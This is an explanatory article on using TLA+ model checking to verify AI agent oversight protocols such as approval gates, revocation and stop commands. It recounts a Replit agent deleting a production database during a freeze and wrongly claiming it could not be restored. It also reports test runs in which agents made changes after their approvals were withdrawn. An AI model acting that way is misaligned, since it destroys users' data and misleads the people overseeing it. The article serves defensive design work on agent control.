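# What model checking an AI agent's oversight protocol proves about the deployed system

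## Oversight protocols, specifications and model checkers

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, for example by editing files, running commands or changing a database. Its oversight protocol is the set of rules and software that determine when it may act, who must approve its actions and how people can stop it. The protocol has a limited number of discrete conditions, such as whether a request is waiting or approved and whether a stop is in force. Engineers can therefore write it as a state machine and run a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state for a violation of a stated property. Companies that build databases and cloud services already use model checkers on their designs. Agents add a difficulty because nobody can write down in advance what the trained model will do. The deployed software may also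 differ from the state machine that passed the check.

### A freeze made of words

In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion occurred during a declared "code and action freeze" and erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze consisted of instructions typed to the agent, including, by SaaStr's count, eleven warnings in capital letters. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the agent then produced a message that the data could not be restored, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, tried the rollback function and it worked. Lemkin tried to impose a freeze again the next day, failed, and concluded that users had no way to enforce one.

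*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, attributes the loss to the lack of a policy check comparing the agent's commands with the freeze, and to a single credential that gave access to both the test data and the live data. Replit has since added restrictions in code. According to its *Development and production databases*, the agent cannot change live data and reads it through a read-only copy, and changes to the live database's structure require the user's approval. Restrictions like these would have blocked the 2025 command however the model interpreted its instructions.

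### Agents, gates and stop commands

The trained model in an agent produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software offers, such as "run this command" or "send this payment". The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and included only products that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and had write access to a computer. Their requests can therefore have effects, meaning lasting changes outside the agent, such as a database write, a payment or a deployment.

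A gate is a component that allows or refuses each requested action. An approval gate holds some requests until a person answers. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line agents ask for confirmation before file edits and commands, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules to deny an action, ask for confirmation, or allow it. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. The software, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the gate permits.

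Permissions can also be revocable, and designs differ in when a revocation takes effect. If a Claude Code user removes a permission while the agent is working, the change now applies from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, the software queued the user's command until the agent finished its turn. Both designs fit the sentence "the user can withdraw permission at any time", so anyone writing a state machine would have to choose between them.

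Approvals raise a similar question, because the facts can change between when a person approves an action and when the software carries it out. *Authorization you build* addresses this by tying each approval to one exact action. The gate stores a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the action's full content), lets the approval expire after fifteen minutes, accepts it only once, and checks again just before execution that the relevant facts still hold. If one student's score changes after a teacher approves the release of 120 grades, the approval no longer counts.

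A stop command halts the agent. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none even though they ran autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Designers also have to decide whether a stop cancels an action that someone approved a second earlier, which they can easily overlook until they write the protocol down precisely.

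### States, behaviours and properties

The best-known language for specifying such protocols is TLA+, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed in the 1990s. It drew wide attention in September 2026, when Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, described using AI to write TLA+ models of parts of Anthropic's software for building agents (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026, *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*).

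*A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2026) defines a state as an assignment of values to variables, and a behaviour as an infinite sequence of states. For a gate, the variables might record which action the agent has requested, whether a person has approved it, and whether a stop is in force. A run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever. A state machine needs two formulas, one for the permitted initial states and one for the permitted steps from one state to the next. The formulas may permit several steps from the same state, and they attach no order or probability to them. An engineer can therefore leave the agent's choice of request open and let the model checker try every choice that the specification includes.

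A few operators express properties of behaviours. "Always P", written □P, means that P holds now and in every later state. "Eventually P", written ◇P, means that P holds now or in some later state. "P leads to Q", written P ⇝ Q, abbreviates □(P ⇒ ◇Q) and means that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. An invariant is a condition on single states that is true in every state of every behaviour of the system.

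The requirement "no effect without prior approval" refers to the past, but TLA+ formulas have no operator for the past. Lamport handles a simpler case, the requirement that a variable must equal 1 before it can equal 2, by adding a second variable that records whether the first has ever equalled 1. For an approval gate, the added variable, wasApproved, records whether a person has approved the action, and the requirement becomes an ordinary invariant, □(executed ⇒ wasApproved). This invariant captures the requirement only if the specification sets wasApproved when a person approves the action. If it sets the variable when the approval screen opens, the invariant can hold even when an action is executed without approval.

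A safety property states that something bad never happens. In Lamport's exact definition, a behaviour satisfies the property if and only if every finite initial part of it does, so any violation occurs at a definite point. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states has a continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite run can refute it. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives an example of each from an automated financial planner. The safety property is that no investment happens before the risk calculation, and the liveness property is that every user request eventually receives a response.

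"A stop leads to a halt" is a liveness property, so an agent that halts a billion years after a stop command satisfies it. "The agent halts within ten seconds of a stop" is a safety property, because eleven seconds of logged activity after a stop would violate it. Operators want the deadline, but Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+ describes the order of events and has no built-in notion of real time. A specification with a deadline therefore needs an explicit clock variable. Lamport still defends the liveness property as useful in practice, since a program that never finishes does not finish soon enough.

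Liveness properties also guard against systems that do nothing, which satisfy most safety properties. A gate that refuses every request, for example, never lets an unapproved one through. Mészáros and colleagues built a teaching example in which several computers elect a leader. In one version, a typing error prevents the system from taking any step, and the safety check still passes.

To prove that a system eventually does something, an engineer needs a fairness assumption, which rules out the system staying idle forever when it could act. Weak fairness guarantees that a step is eventually taken if it stays possible, while strong fairness guarantees this even if the step keeps becoming possible with interruptions. If the software can process a stop request only between tool calls, that step is possible repeatedly but not continuously, so weak fairness does not guarantee that it ever occurs.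 The model checker takes the chosen assumption as given and does not check whether the deployed system's scheduler satisfies it.

### What TLC checks

TLC, the main model checker for TLA+, starts from the permitted initial states, computes every state reachable in one step, and repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. It checks the invariants in every state it finds. When one fails, TLC prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps from an initial state to the violation. In the election example, Mészáros and colleagues change a rule so that a computer can vote twice, and the checker returns a six-step run that ends with two leaders. A counterexample to a liveness property has to be infinite, so TLC prints a finite path whose end repeats forever.

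This search covers orderings of events that testing would almost never produce, but it takes a lot of computation. The correct version of the election has 38 states with three computers and more than a million with nine. Specialists call this growth state explosion, and it happens because each added variable multiplies the number of states. If a gate keeps each request in one of five conditions, ten independent requests give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, states.

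Engineers respond by fixing small limits, such as two agents, three requests and one approver. In this bounded checking, TLC covers every behaviour within those limits and none beyond them. *Anumati* (2026), which describes a consent protocol for agents that call on one another, is a typical case. It reports a TLC check limited to three policy versions, two capability versions and four logged events per period of consent, and states that the result is no proof for other values. The check would miss a fault that appears only after a longer series of policy changes.

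Checking small instances still finds many design errors, because a fault in the order of events often needs only two or three participants to appear. Lamport calls the method very effective at detecting errors and leaves it to engineering judgment whether checking a few small instances gives enough confidence in the whole design. A claim about instances of every size requires a mathematical proof. TLA+ has a proof tool, but Mészáros and colleagues describe its automation as limited, particularly for liveness properties.

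### Refinement

Everything so far concerns the specification, the precise description of the behaviours a system is allowed to have. Refinement is the relation that would carry a result over to a program. A program refines a specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the program. In logic, this means that the formula for the program implies the formula for the specification. So if the specification implies a property, such as "no effect without approval", any program that refines it also has that property.

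Real programs have more variables and take smaller steps than specifications do, but they can still satisfy them. Lamport gives the example of a clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds. It is still an hour-and-minute clock, because most of its ticks leave the hours and minutes unchanged and the hour-and-minute specification allows steps that change neither. Similarly, a gate may run thousands of instructions to carry out what the specification describes as a single step from "waiting" to "approved". Someone has to state which program states correspond to which specification states. Under that mapping, the specification must allow every behaviour of the program, so one forgotten error handler that releases a request without approval means the program doesn't satisfy it.

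### Requirement, specification, code and deployment

People often say a team has "verified the system", but "system" can mean the requirement, the specification, the code or the deployment. TLC examines only the specification. The requirement is what people care about, in Lemkin's case that his customers' records survive the freeze. The specification is a formula meant to capture that requirement, for instance that every step during a freeze leaves the production database unchanged. The code is the program text of the gate, and the deployment is that code running with particular credentials, settings, operators and neighbouring software.

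The requirement, the code and the running system can each differ from the specification. A requirement may be impossible to formalise, and Wayne observes that no formal method can help someone who does not know how to express a property as a formula. Code may never have matched its specification, or may stop matching it when programmers change one and not the other. Engineers can look for such mismatches by trace validation, in which they log a real run and use the model checker to test whether the specification allows it. Even when the code stays the same, Lamport warns, a small change in the hardware, the operating system or the other programs on a machine can expose errors in a concurrent program that has run correctly for years.

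The Replit case illustrates the last gap. If Replit had specified a gate with separate development and production databases, and a rule refusing all writes to production during a freeze, TLC would have found no violation, and programmers could have implemented the rule perfectly. But SaaStr discovered only afterwards that in its set-up the two were a single database. A permitted write to "development" would have destroyed the customers' records without breaking any rule in the specification. The separation of the two databases is an environment assumption, a condition outside the protocol on which the proof depends. Replit still tells users how to check whether an older application uses one database for both.

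People disagree about the value of the check mainly because they give different weight to these gaps. The most confident view is that a verified gate limits what the agent can do, whatever the trained model outputs, provided that every effect must pass through the gate (a condition called complete mediation). A more modest view is that model checking finds design mistakes, often ones well worth finding, but cannot certify the system that is then built and run. Sceptics argue that the most important properties, such as whether an approver understood the action under review, lie outside the protocol, so checking the protocol's states cannot establish them.

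## A worked example: an approval gate with a stop command

A gate for a single action is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an agent needs approval to deploy a new version of a program. One person can approve the deployment and later withdraw the approval, and an operator can issue a stop. Three variables describe the situation: grant is none, live or revoked; progress is idle, checked or done; and stop is false or true. They start as none, idle and false, and five steps can change them.

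| Step | Who decides when | Possible when | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | approver | grant is none | grant becomes live |
| Revoke | approver | grant is live | grant becomes revoked |
| Stop | operator | stop is false | stop becomes true |
| Check | agent | progress is idle, grant is live, stop is false | progress becomes checked |
| Commit | agent | progress is checked | progress becomes done |

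The gate's software runs the check only when the agent requests it, and the deployment starts only when the agent sends it. The agent may do both at once, wait an hour in between, or never request the check.

TLA+ writes each step as a formula in which a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The Check step, for example, is progress = idle ∧ grant = live ∧ stop = false ∧ progress′ = checked ∧ grant′ = grant ∧ stop′ = stop. The full specification is Init ∧ □[Next]ᵥ, where Init describes the starting values, Next means "one of the five steps", and v stands for the three variables together. The second part means that every step either is a Next step or leaves all three variables unchanged. Lamport says that a formula of this kind describes what the system may do, not what it must do.

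Every Commit must happen with a live grant and no stop. This requirement concerns a step, so it takes the form that Wayne calls an action property: □[Commit ⇒ (grant = live ∧ stop = false)]ᵥ. An invariant on the three variables could not express it. If the approver revokes the grant just before the Commit, the deployment is unauthorised, but the run ends with grant revoked, progress done and stop false, exactly as it would if the approver had revoked the grant after an authorised Commit.

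### Fourteen states and a counterexample

The variables have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of values. While progress is idle, the approver and the operator can produce all six combinations of grant and stop. Check is possible in only one of these, with a live grant and no stop. After Check, the approver can still revoke the grant and the operator can still stop, which gives four states with progress checked. Commit is possible in all four and leads to four more with progress done, for a total of 14 reachable states.

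In the four unreachable states, grant is none but progress is checked or done. So every deployment that goes through was approved at some point, and a team that required only "no effect without prior approval" would see the check pass.

The stronger requirement fails. Only one of the four states in which Commit is possible has a live grant and no stop. The following run ends in a violation.

| Step | grant | progress | stop |
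|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | idle | false |
| Approve | live | idle | false |
| Check | live | checked | false |
| Revoke | revoked | checked | false |
| Commit | revoked | done | false |

No shorter run violates the requirement, because a Commit needs an earlier Check, a Check needs an earlier Approve, and something has to change between Check and Commit. Replacing Revoke with Stop gives a second counterexample of the same length.

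Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and security advisories for agent products record real cases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested for this error in coding agents that fixed a bug, ran the tests and published the result. The approval to publish to production was revoked after the agent had read it, without notice to the agent. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code repository, the three models that reliably finished the task made all twelve of the publications whose approval had been revoked. When the service checked the approval in the same transaction as the write, none went through.

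Whether the run is an error depends on what the designers mean by revocation. In Claude Code, removing a permission takes effect at the next tool call, so a call already under way may finish. A team that wants this rule should require a live grant at every Check, as the gate above does. One of the properties checked in *Anumati* is looser still. It allows a call only if the chain of consent decisions contains an acceptance. Because records never leave the chain, that property, taken by itself, would allow calls long after a withdrawal.

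### Merging the check and the commit

The repair is to combine Check and Commit into a single step, Execute, which is possible when progress is idle, the grant is live and there is no stop. Execute sets progress to done. Removing the value "checked" leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The six idle states are reachable as before. Execute is possible in only one of them, and its result, with or without a later revocation or stop, gives four states with progress done. Ten states are therefore reachable. The requirement, now applied to Execute, holds because the only Execute step among them starts with a live grant and no stop.

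The proof is short because the requirement is also the condition for taking the Execute step. The hard part is showing that nobody can revoke approval or issue a stop command during Execute. This is an assumption in the specification, and the model checker doesn't test it.

The check could also pass because a mistyped condition made Execute impossible. To catch this, Lamport recommends checking a property that should be false, here that progress is never done. The model checker should report the two-step run Approve, Execute as a counterexample. Engineers can also break the specification on purpose. If they remove the condition on stop, the checker should find the run Approve, Stop, Execute. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies this test to a larger model of an agent that plans, calls tools and learns. The model's five invariants hold in all 273 reachable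 states, and the checker finds a shortest counterexample for each of five deliberately broken versions.

### Why the result covers every agent

The specification puts no limit on when the agent takes Execute. This freedom lets the result carry over to agents that nobody can specify.

Suppose an agent can affect the variables grant, progress and stop only through the modelled steps, though its choices may depend on its prompt, its memory or random numbers. Every run of the system with this agent begins in the specified starting state, and each later step either is a modelled step or changes none of the three variables. The sequence of values these variables take is therefore a behaviour that the specification allows. If every behaviour the specification allows satisfies the requirement, so does every run with this agent. The specification leaves the approver and the operator equally free,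 so the argument also covers people who approve and revoke at awkward moments.

Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* (1997) studies systems whose behaviour depends on an unpredictable environment. It shows that for requirements on every run, it is enough to check the system with a "maximal environment", which leaves every choice open. Here the gate is the system and the agent is part of its environment. Their *Robust Satisfaction* (1999) shows that the result for such requirements still holds when environments can have hidden variables, free choices and infinitely many states. This part of the argument therefore does not depend on the size or opacity of the trained model.

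They do matter for requirements that something be possible. Kupferman and Vardi's example is a machine that dispenses ham or cheese sandwiches. With a maximal environment, it can always eventually serve ham, but if everyone in the queue dislikes ham, it never will. Likewise, the specification allows an approved deployment to go ahead, but an agent that never asks for approval will never deploy anything. Letting the agent choose freely therefore makes it hardest to show that nothing bad happens, but easiest to show that something good can happen.

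The subset argument also works for liveness properties, but proving them usually requires a fairness assumption. If that assumption is about the agent's own steps, the result covers only agents that satisfy it.

### What "confined" and "atomic" assume

An agent is confined to the modelled steps if it has no other way to change grant, progress or stop, and no other way to deploy. A second set of deployment credentials would break this assumption. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which presents a language for dividing software work between people and agents, states the same limit for its own guarantees. Its rule that agents can use only the tools exposed to them does not hold if an agent has tool access outside the controlled channel.

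The tools must also be confined. In the specification, Execute changes only progress. A deployment script that also reset the stop flag would take a step that isn't in the table. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes this dependence on tool behavior explicit. Before a tool call, its gate must show that every state predicted by a model of the tool satisfies the contract. The paper notes that a wrong model could invalidate safety in practice. It also requires the model to predict at least one resulting state, because a model that predicted none would pass every test.

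Self-approval is harder to notice, because it breaks none of the formulas. If the agent can press the approval button, its runs still consist of Approve followed by Execute, and every Execute still happens with a live grant. The table's "Who decides when" column is a comment for readers and has no counterpart in the specification. To rule out self-approval, the specification would need a variable recording who approved, and the deployed system would need a way to stop the agent from posing as someone else.

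Treating Execute as atomic means assuming that no revocation or stop can take effect between reading the two values and making the deployment final. The real code will need many instructions to do this. A common rule, which Lamport analyses, lets engineers treat several instructions as one step if at most one of them touches data that other processes share, because instructions that only touch private data can be reordered with other processes' steps without affecting the result. Execute does not qualify because it reads an approval and a stop flag that other people can change, and it writes to a system that other people use. Swapping Revoke and Commit leads to the same final state, but the requirement is about their order.

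Software therefore has to enforce the atomicity, for example with a lock that makes revocations wait until the write is complete. This is fairly easy if one database holds the approval, the stop flag and the deployment record. If separate services hold them, a lock in one cannot keep the others from changing. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation that names the exact effect, expires, and works only once. The deployment service uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the write.

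A reservation guarantees less than Execute does, because it can outlast the approval behind it. If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the write can come up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With one-minute reservations and clocks accurate to a second, an agent could deploy 62 seconds after the approval service last confirmed the grant. An accurate specification of such a system has an extra variable for the reservation and a weaker requirement. Modeling a slow exchange between services as one instantaneous step is a known weakness of industrial specifications.

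Even an atomic check can go wrong when there are several approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an owner gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for the new version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. If the gate checks separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval matches the current version, both checks pass, even though no live approval covers version 8. The gate has to find a single approval that meets every condition. The worked example cannot show this error because its grant is one word that doesn't specify an action or a version.

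### Making the agent halt

After a Stop, Execute is no longer possible, but the agent can keep running, reading files and using computing time. To model an actual shutdown, we can add a variable halted, initially false, and a step Halt that is possible when stop is true and halted is false. The new variable doubles the number of combinations to 24, of which 15 are reachable. The requirement is stop ⇝ halted, read as "stop leads to halted".

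This requirement fails. The counterexample is a run in which nothing ever changes after a Stop, which the specification allows because it describes only what may happen. To prove the requirement, we must assume weak fairness for Halt, which means that Halt eventually happens if it stays possible. Lamport writes this as □ENABLED⟨Halt⟩ᵥ ⇝ ⟨Halt⟩ᵥ, where ENABLED means that the step is possible in the current state, and the angle brackets mean that the step changes at least one variable.

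This assumption makes the proof easy. No step sets stop back to false, and only Halt changes halted. So after a Stop, Halt remains possible until it happens. Under the assumption, Halt cannot remain possible forever without happening, so it must eventually happen.

The formula is the same whoever performs the halt, but the assumption behind it is very different. Suppose first that the agent has to end its own process when it sees the stop. Weak fairness then assumes that the learned component will not ignore a stop forever. Nothing in the state machine supports that assumption, because an agent that ignores every stop can still keep to the modelled steps and satisfy the safety requirement. The liveness result applies only to agents that eventually obey, so it is close to circular as evidence that the agent will obey, which is what worries operators.

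Now suppose that a supervisor, a separate program outside the agent's control, ends the agent's process. The same assumption is then about ordinary software, so engineers can read the supervisor's code and test whether it restarts after a crash and has the authority to end the process. They may still be wrong, but they no longer have to predict what a trained model will choose. The result again covers every confined agent, as long as no agent can make Halt impossible.

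Agents can easily acquire that power by accident. Suppose the supervisor can end the process only between tool calls. Strong fairness then guarantees a halt as long as every call returns. But if the agent starts a call that never returns, Halt is never possible again. The agent never halts, yet the run satisfies both weak and strong fairness, since neither requires an impossible step. To exclude this run, the condition for Halt must depend only on things the agent cannot influence. The supervisor must therefore be able to interrupt a call halfway, which can leave a half-finished deployment that someone has to deal with.

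Assuming instead that Halt eventually happens whenever it is possible, even for a moment, would forbid the agent to start an endless call just after a stop, although no software prevents the agent from doing so. Lamport shows the same problem in an example where two processes must take turns using a resource. In the actual program, both can end up waiting for each other forever. Assuming that each process always takes its next step once that step becomes possible removes this deadlock from the specification, because it forbids the steps that lead there. Lamport's rule is that a fairness assumption may exclude infinite runs in which something never happens, but must leave every permitted finite run able to continue.

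### Adding a deadline

The stricter requirement that the agent halt within ten seconds of a stop command is a safety property, but the specification needs a clock to express it. Counting steps isn't enough, because ten steps might take a millisecond or a day.

*Real-Time Model Checking is Really Simple* (Lamport, 2005) treats time as an ordinary variable that a step called Tick increases. For the gate, each Tick represents one second, and a variable elapsed counts the Ticks that occur while stop is true and halted is false. The requirement is □(elapsed ≤ 10). A Stop followed by eleven Ticks violates it. Weak fairness for Halt does not rule out this run, because Halt could still come later.

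In Lamport's method, an upper limit on how long something takes becomes a condition on Tick. If Tick cannot occur when elapsed has reached ten and the agent has not halted, the requirement holds, but only because the specification excludes every run in which the eleventh second passes before the agent halts. Lamport admits in the later book that most people find the idea of a program constraining time "mind-boggling". The formula describes a system that meets its timing limits, but a slow computer can still miss them.

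The check is more informative when each part of the shutdown has its own time limit. Suppose the supervisor notices a stop command within four seconds and ends the process within another five. The model checker can then show that the agent halts within nine seconds. If noticing the command can take six seconds, the model checker finds a run in which the agent takes eleven seconds to halt. Engineers can measure both times on the real machines, although a later shutdown could take longer than any they measured.

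A deadline requirement can also pass even though the agent never halts. Suppose Halt again has to wait for a tool call that never returns. After ten Ticks, the deadline blocks Tick and the unfinished call blocks Halt. Time in the specification then stops, so elapsed never exceeds ten and the requirement passes. Lamport's safeguard is to check separately that every finite run can continue in a way that lets time grow without limit.

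### What the check did and did not establish

For the specification, the check established that:

- with separate Check and Commit steps, every deployment has an earlier approval, but a deployment can follow a revocation or a stop;
- with the atomic Execute step, no timing by the agent, the approver or the operator leads to a deployment without a live grant or during a stop;
- a stop leads to a halt if nothing can make Halt impossible in the meantime and whoever performs it eventually does so.

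It did not establish that:

- the deployed software makes Execute atomic, or that the agent has no other way to deploy;
- the approval came from a person, or that this person approved the same version that the agent deployed;
- the gate works with several requests or with a new approval after a revocation, since the specification has one request and a revoked grant never becomes live again;
- the supervisor is running when the operator needs it, or that real shutdowns meet the assumed time limits;
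- the approver understood the deployment or was right to allow it.

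## The case that a verified gate holds whatever the agent does

The safety result in the worked example held for every agent confined to the modelled steps. Defenders of the most confident view of verification build on this result. They argue that nobody can specify a trained model, but engineers can specify and verify the small deterministic program between the model and its effects. If that program is correct and the agent cannot bypass it, the model cannot cause an effect that the rules forbid, even if it is mistaken, manipulated or hostile.

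Some product teams have reached a similar position through practice. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent works on live cloud services, where human review of its actions limited its autonomy and permanent credentials increased the risk. The team therefore moved control out of the model and into the runtime around it, according to *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026).

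### The reference monitor

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Nobody could vouch for all the programs on such a machine, so the report described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a record of what that program may do. The report required that programs be unable to tamper with this component, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

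Complete mediation requires every access the agent makes to go through the monitor, so a second set of credentials would defeat it. Tamper resistance means that the agent cannot alter the gate's code, its rules or its record of approvals. This is hard to guarantee if the gate runs in the same process as code the agent has written. The size limit exists so that people can verify the monitor. They can examine all 14 states of the gate in the previous section, but they have no comparable description of a trained model.

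NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a runtime for agents, follows this pattern. Each agent works in a sandbox, where the operating system's kernel controls which files and networks it can reach. These controls also apply to code the agent generates and programs it starts. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing network requests. It holds the real credentials and inserts them only into requests that pass, so the agent never has credentials it could use by another route.

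A sandbox is usually much larger than the rules it enforces, and developers may need different methods to check the two. *Tether* (2026) combines a machine-checked policy engine with a sandbox that tracks the agent's processes, files and network calls. Its developers tested the sandbox by fuzzing, or running it on large numbers of generated inputs.

### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) established a limit on what such monitors can do. It covers monitors that check a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Their decisions can depend on what has happened so far in the run, but not on what will happen later or on other runs that might have occurred.

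Suppose a monitor of this kind enforces a rule exactly, stopping all the runs that break it and no others. It stops each of those runs after a finite number of steps, and it would stop any other run that began with the same steps, so every run with that beginning must break the rule. A safety property is a rule for which every violating run has such a beginning, so a monitor that can only block enforces only safety properties.

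A gate can enforce "no deployment without a live grant", because it can block the forbidden step before it happens, but it cannot enforce "every approved deployment eventually happens", because no finite delay breaks that rule. It also cannot enforce some rules about secrecy. Whether an agent's messages reveal a secret depends on whether they would have been different if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Designers can substitute a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "no message to outsiders after the agent has read a secret file", but this also blocks some harmless messages.

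A gate that only refuses requests cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot make an agent's process end within ten seconds of a stop, because the process can keep computing without requesting anything. *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, showed that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties outside the safety class. Defenders of verified gates can accept Schneider's limit, since most rules in an oversight protocol forbid something, but the limit means that a gate alone cannot shut the agent down.

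### A hostile partition on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested confinement against human attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began in 2012, and one of its test vehicles was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, describes the work. In 2013, professional penetration testers hired by DARPA broke into the original version of the helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

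Engineers then rebuilt the software of the helicopter's mission computer on seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers had produced a machine-checked proof that the code does only what its specification allows, and a further proof that, under this specification, a program cannot change memory without the right to do so. On top of the kernel, the engineers divided the mission software into partitions that could communicate only through declared channels. They left the camera software unverified, in an ordinary Linux system inside a virtual machine that formed one of the partitions.

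DARPA gave the attackers full control of the Linux partition and asked them to reach the rest of the aircraft from there, but they failed. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its flight safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

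The Linux partition was in much the same situation as an AI agent. It was large, had no specification and was controlled by people trying to do damage, and the engineers did not have to predict what those people would try. The result supports the claim that confinement can work against an adversary, at least against the attacks one capable team tried in the time it had.

But the proof covered only the helicopter's kernel. It relied on the hardware behaving as modelled, and it did not make messages over permitted channels harmless, so the programs that received them had to handle bad ones safely. The attackers could also do whatever they wanted inside their own partition. That matters little for a camera, but a coding agent's partition may contain the files its owner wants to protect.

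The seL4 proof was also expensive, taking about 20 person-years. The trading firm Jane Street, which for decades considered formal methods not worth their cost, calls the kernel "a profound achievement" but also cites it as an example of how high that cost can be.

### Approvals at the moment of writing

The helicopter's engineers could decide before take-off which channels to permit. But people grant and withdraw an agent's approvals while it works, so its gate must check whether an approval still covers an action when the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization.

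The argument begins with 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In twelve, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For instance, the approval screen omitted part of a command, or an approval for one directory also worked in another. In the other five, an approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common these faults are in agent products generally.

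The division into twelve and five matters when writing a specification. A model checker can find timing errors in the worked example's state machine, but it can't find the twelve mismatches there because the machine doesn't record which action the person approved.

Santos-Grueiro's rule does record it. The sink, meaning the component that makes an effect permanent, must find a complete justification J for the exact effect c in the current state of the system. J consists of a grant g, a set of facts P, a set of prerequisites O, a binding b and a path e. It is valid when eight conditions hold together:

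Valid(J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shape | J contains every part that the policy demands, exactly once |
| Trusted | each part comes from a service entitled to issue it |
| Coherent | every part names J as the justification it belongs to |
| Live | the grant is in force and names the whole effect |
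| Current | the facts on which the approval depends still hold |
| Ready | the steps that must come first have finished |
| Bound | the request matches the approved effect in target, operation and content |
| Eligible | nobody has cancelled the task or branch that sent the request |

The sink allows the effect if at least one valid J exists. If two people have approved the same action and one withdraws, the other approval is still enough.

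The Coherent condition prevents the two-approval error described in the previous section, in which a gate combines the live grant of one approval with the current ticket version of the other and so accepts an approval that nobody gave. The gate should check that a single justification satisfies every condition (∃J ∀condition), but the faulty gate checks only that each condition is satisfied by some justification (∀condition ∃J). Coherent prevents the mixture by requiring every part to name the justification it belongs to. When Santos-Grueiro removed this requirement from a gate built for LangChain, a framework for writing agents, the gate accepted the mixed approval. This error has so far appeared only in constructed cases, not in any of the 17 advisories.

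Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check. In the proof's model, people can revoke grants, change versions and cancel tasks in any order between writes. The central theorem is that if no write bypasses the sink, and each check is atomic with its write, then every write in the log had a valid justification when it happened. The proof uses induction on the sequence of events, so it covers runs of any length. In the model, the agent only makes requests and names possible justifications, so the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

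The Lean development contains 139 theorems, 20 of which are counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. One shows that a write outside the sink can lack authority, and another shows that a write can also lack authority when it relies on a check made before a revocation.

#### Telling the agent the rule instead

Santos-Grueiro tested how reliably five models follow the rule without a gate. Each model was given 18 tasks that involved permanent changes to local services, with a prompt that permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorised effect. Each cell covers 36 runs, except where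 the provider's safety filter refused some of Claude Fable's.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

GPT, Fable and Sonnet almost always obeyed the rule once they received notice of the change. With only a status tool, GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and the others checked much less often. When there was no signal, some violations were unavoidable because the agent's tools could not show that an approval had been withdrawn. Better models would not fix this, since an owner can always revoke an approval just after the agent's last check.

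Task-success scores can hide such violations. In three customer-service tasks from a standard benchmark, the official scoring program gave full credit for changes that agents made after the customer's approval had lapsed, because it checked only the final database.

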